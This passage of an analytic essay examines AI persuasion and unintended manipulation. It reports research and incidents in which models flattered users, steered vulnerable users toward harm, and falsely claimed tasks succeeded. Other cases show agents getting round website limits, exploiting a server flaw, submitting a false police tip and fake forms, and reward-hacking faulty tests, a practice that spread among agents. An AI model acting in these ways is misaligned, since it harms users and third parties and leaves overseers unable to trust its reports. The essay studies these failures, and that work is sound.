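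Competition offers less protection in the last row of the table, because the owner of a popular chatbot controls what it argues and no rival takes part in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that supply it even if every campaign had equal access.

### Which sceptical premises survive?

Felix Simon, a sceptic about AI misinformation, accepts that AI systems are good persuaders. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he doubts that companies or campaigns can easily turn this ability into influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that superhuman persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world at all.

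The lack of visible effects in the 2026 midterms fits that view, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive conversations with AI are, because AI's best-known role in those elections was making advertisements. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who formerly worked at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting with conversational AI. If few had learned to use it, even a powerful method would have had little visible effect.

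Simon and Altay had suggested that persuasion is hard because people ignore most messages and distrust unfamiliar sources. The experiments contradict the point about distrust, at least once a conversation has begun. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. But people still ignore most messages, and some campaigns send 100 texts to get one or two conversations.

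Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has now outperformed trained people at changing opinions and raising small donations, which weakens the forecast but does not refute it. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and many people are glad to give to charity.

The claim that demand limits misinformation also still holds, but more narrowly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, so people can acquire false beliefs they were not looking for. Nobody has shown that they then look for more misinformation. Scarce attention and weak demand still limit campaigns that have to find an audience, but they offer much less protection to people who already ask a chatbot for information. For those people, the main reassurance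 is the small effect that Kalla found.

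## Do systems manipulate people when nobody intends it?

In nearly all the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to change people's minds. The argument from precedent would be stronger if models also manipulated people without being told to, as a side effect of ordinary training. Researchers have looked for this in models trained to please users or win over audiences, and AI companies have reported unintended behaviour in their own products and tests.

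### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies collect free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users, and training on these ratings could make a chatbot more popular. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what else such training might do. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training, let it talk to users simulated by other language models, trained it on the simulated users' ratings, and repeated the process with each new version.

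| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice to someone unsure about, say, trying smoking | The user's enjoyment after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users took it |
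| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first tests, every simulated user rewarded it. In a further test of the therapy setting, only some did, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

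Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. If a chatbot gave harmful replies to 90% of the vulnerable 2% of users, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 40% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not help much either, since the manipulative models often scored no worse on them than before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harm only slightly but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

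Only some of these settings resemble Russell's mechanism. The therapy chatbot gives users what they already want, so by Kasirzadeh and Evans's test it is not tampering with their preferences. The advice chatbot is closer to Russell's worked example, because it changes what the user does and receives higher ratings later in the same conversation. But Williams and colleagues made the risky choice turn out well for the user, a set-up they call unrealistic. They think it is plausible that a minority of real users would reward harmful replies, but a simulation can't show how large that minority is.

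### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The training reinforced the more popular message and discarded the other. A second method also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

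The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no gain. Deceptive messages are those that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent a product or contain disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
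| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80, when the news story had said at least 78. In the sixth row, Llama's social media posts became more popular but less deceptive.

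El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. For sales and elections, their summary pairs gains from one model or training method with rises in deception from another, so those pairs do not show how much deception accompanied a given gain.

Some of the changes are also very small. Assuming each model wrote one message for each of the 1,024 test items, Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from about nine to 13, which could easily be chance. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance.

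El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, very close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. This suggests that the gain in popularity was real, but not that the deceptive pitches caused it.

This kind of training resembles the practice that worried Christiano, in which a company keeps whichever version of its product scores best on some measure. A company could train its sales chatbot this way without meaning to deceive anyone, and would find out about the false claims only if it checked for them.

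### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

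OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. This early assessment did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

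Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval was a poor way to find problems with the model, because OpenAI had partly trained it to win that approval.

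The episode supports Williams and colleagues' claim that training on approval can go wrong, but not their more alarming result that a model can learn to single out vulnerable people. OpenAI described a general change in the model's manner and did not report any such targeting. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so targeting only 2% of them would have affected 10 million people.

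OpenAI corrected this problem in days, whereas Instagram's harm to teenagers went years without a substantial remedy. The flattery was obvious, and the company could go back to the earlier version. Subtler manipulation might have lasted much longer. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was an industry-wide problem and that fully fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

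### Unintended actions on real websites

A model might also influence someone as a means to another goal. In 2026 case studies, Anthropic describes models pursuing their own aims against a user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker. In some of its earlier test scenarios, models resorted to blackmail, and the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing that behaviour.

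Other problems came to light outside such scenarios. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. No user had asked for harm, and the models were not trying to hold anyone's attention. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details of several:

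- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the server's software, used it to run commands there, and completed its calculation.
- Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens, the digital keys that a website gives to browsers, to get public data without paying the usual fee.
- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to a practice copy.
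- Claude Haiku 4.5, told to stop before the final step of a form, submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

The false police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It left the name and contact fields of the tip form blank and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

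Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, but the site marked it as spam and no investigator received it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in October, a delay they called unacceptable. Claude also submitted 20 fake applications for US visas during the tests, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, which draws on a Bloomberg report.

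The tip is weak evidence of manipulation. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis might change this view. The police objected that the system had presented made-up information as a witness's account. That would be dangerous even without any intent to deceive, because a detective who believed the tip would have wasted time on it.

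Anthropic calls most of the cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. According to Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, the company explains that if training mistakenly rewards a workaround, Claude can learn the method and use it elsewhere. In many of the cases, Claude's instructions were also ambiguous or impossible to follow.

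Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could verify its safeguards. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that new detection systems blocked every one of the reported actions when the company tested them on those cases. That is encouraging, but a system designed after an incident ought to catch it, and future workarounds may look different.

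### Cheating that spreads among agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether one agent's bad example affects the rest. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

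Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. If the right answer was 12, for example, the test might accept only 13. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned 13 just for that test, although its instructions prohibited this. The table compares what gpt-5.6-luna agents did in several of the experiments.

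| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round of one experiment, 33% of team agents cheated before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

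Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and marked no work as accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But cheating did not always spread. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to have depended on the agent still being able to see the earlier conversation.

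Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, a cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. Once the cheat was accepted within the system, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

More agents cheated when they saw code that worked, particularly code marked as accepted, and they did not need to persuade one another. When the cheater posted a message recommending its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. The study therefore measures the spread of rule-breaking and does not show agents manipulating each other or people.

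Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models also differed greatly in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

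Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody planted the first cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had passed the other 34 without solving them, so the score showed all 71 as solved.

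### An old failure or a new one?

One reading of these cases is that the failure people blame on feeds has reappeared in stronger systems. Thumbs-up ratings, wins with an audience and passed tests are all proxy objectives, and in each case a system scored well in a way its makers did not want. Anthropic attributes its models' workarounds to rewards it gave by mistake, which fits this reading. On this view, feeds are a sound precedent for stronger systems, and better objectives should prevent much of the harm. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Anthropic is revising its training so that workarounds earn no reward.

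The weakness of this reading is that it can explain almost any failure afterwards. Nobody studying feeds in 2016 could have used it to predict that a program would send the police a false tip. It gives developers good reason to expect trouble from a flawed measure, but little idea of what kind or how serious.

On the other reading, the precedent understates the danger because systems that plan and act can fail in ways no feed could. A feed chooses among existing posts. It can't invent a witness, break into a university server to finish a calculation, or leave working code for other systems to copy. This claim is more modest than Alexander's view of superintelligence as a new kind of actor, because it assumes only abilities that current agents have. Anthropic expects that agents could eventually interact with one another more than people interact with each other or with agents, before anyone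 understands how to make such interactions go well.

Groups of automated systems are not entirely new, since interacting trading algorithms caused the flash crash of 2010. The larger change is that each system can do more than a trading program, which could only buy and sell. An agent with a web browser can use almost any site a person can.

The two readings are compatible, because a familiar cause can have new effects. Developers could test how much the first reading explains by correcting the rewards and seeing which failures remain. If agents stopped working around restrictions once training no longer rewarded it, the first reading would be largely sufficient; otherwise, developers would have to look for another cause. They would learn little from either result about how dangerous a more capable agent might be, and the website incidents did too little harm to settle that question.

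### Who is responsible?

Some people would object to this section's title, because people chose every objective and deployment. OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward and released the model despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic sent a model to random websites without a rule about submitting forms. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Gebru and her co-authors warned that blaming "the AI" hides decisions like these.

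In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". After Claude's false tip, the police and a Federal Trade Commission official also addressed their demands to companies. The law may be less clear, because Pennsylvania's offence of false reporting applies to "a person" who knowingly gives police false information, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Claude is not a person in law, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it. This law therefore does not seem to cover the tip, though a company can still be responsible for it.

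The people responsible for a system's behaviour may still be unable to predict it. El and Zou chose to reward popularity, but they also told their models to be truthful, and most of the models still became more deceptive. In a team of agents, one company may have trained the model, another may run the team and a third may have written the faulty test. Each is partly responsible for the result, even if none of them expected it.

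Each published case makes it harder for a company to excuse manipulation as an unintended side effect. A company that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings in 2023 might reasonably have called the resulting flattery a side effect. Since the GPT-4o withdrawal, companies that train this way have had a public warning to check for flattery. If a company finds the problem and keeps the model because users like it, the harm is no longer a side effect and belongs with the cases in which companies knowingly profited from their feeds.
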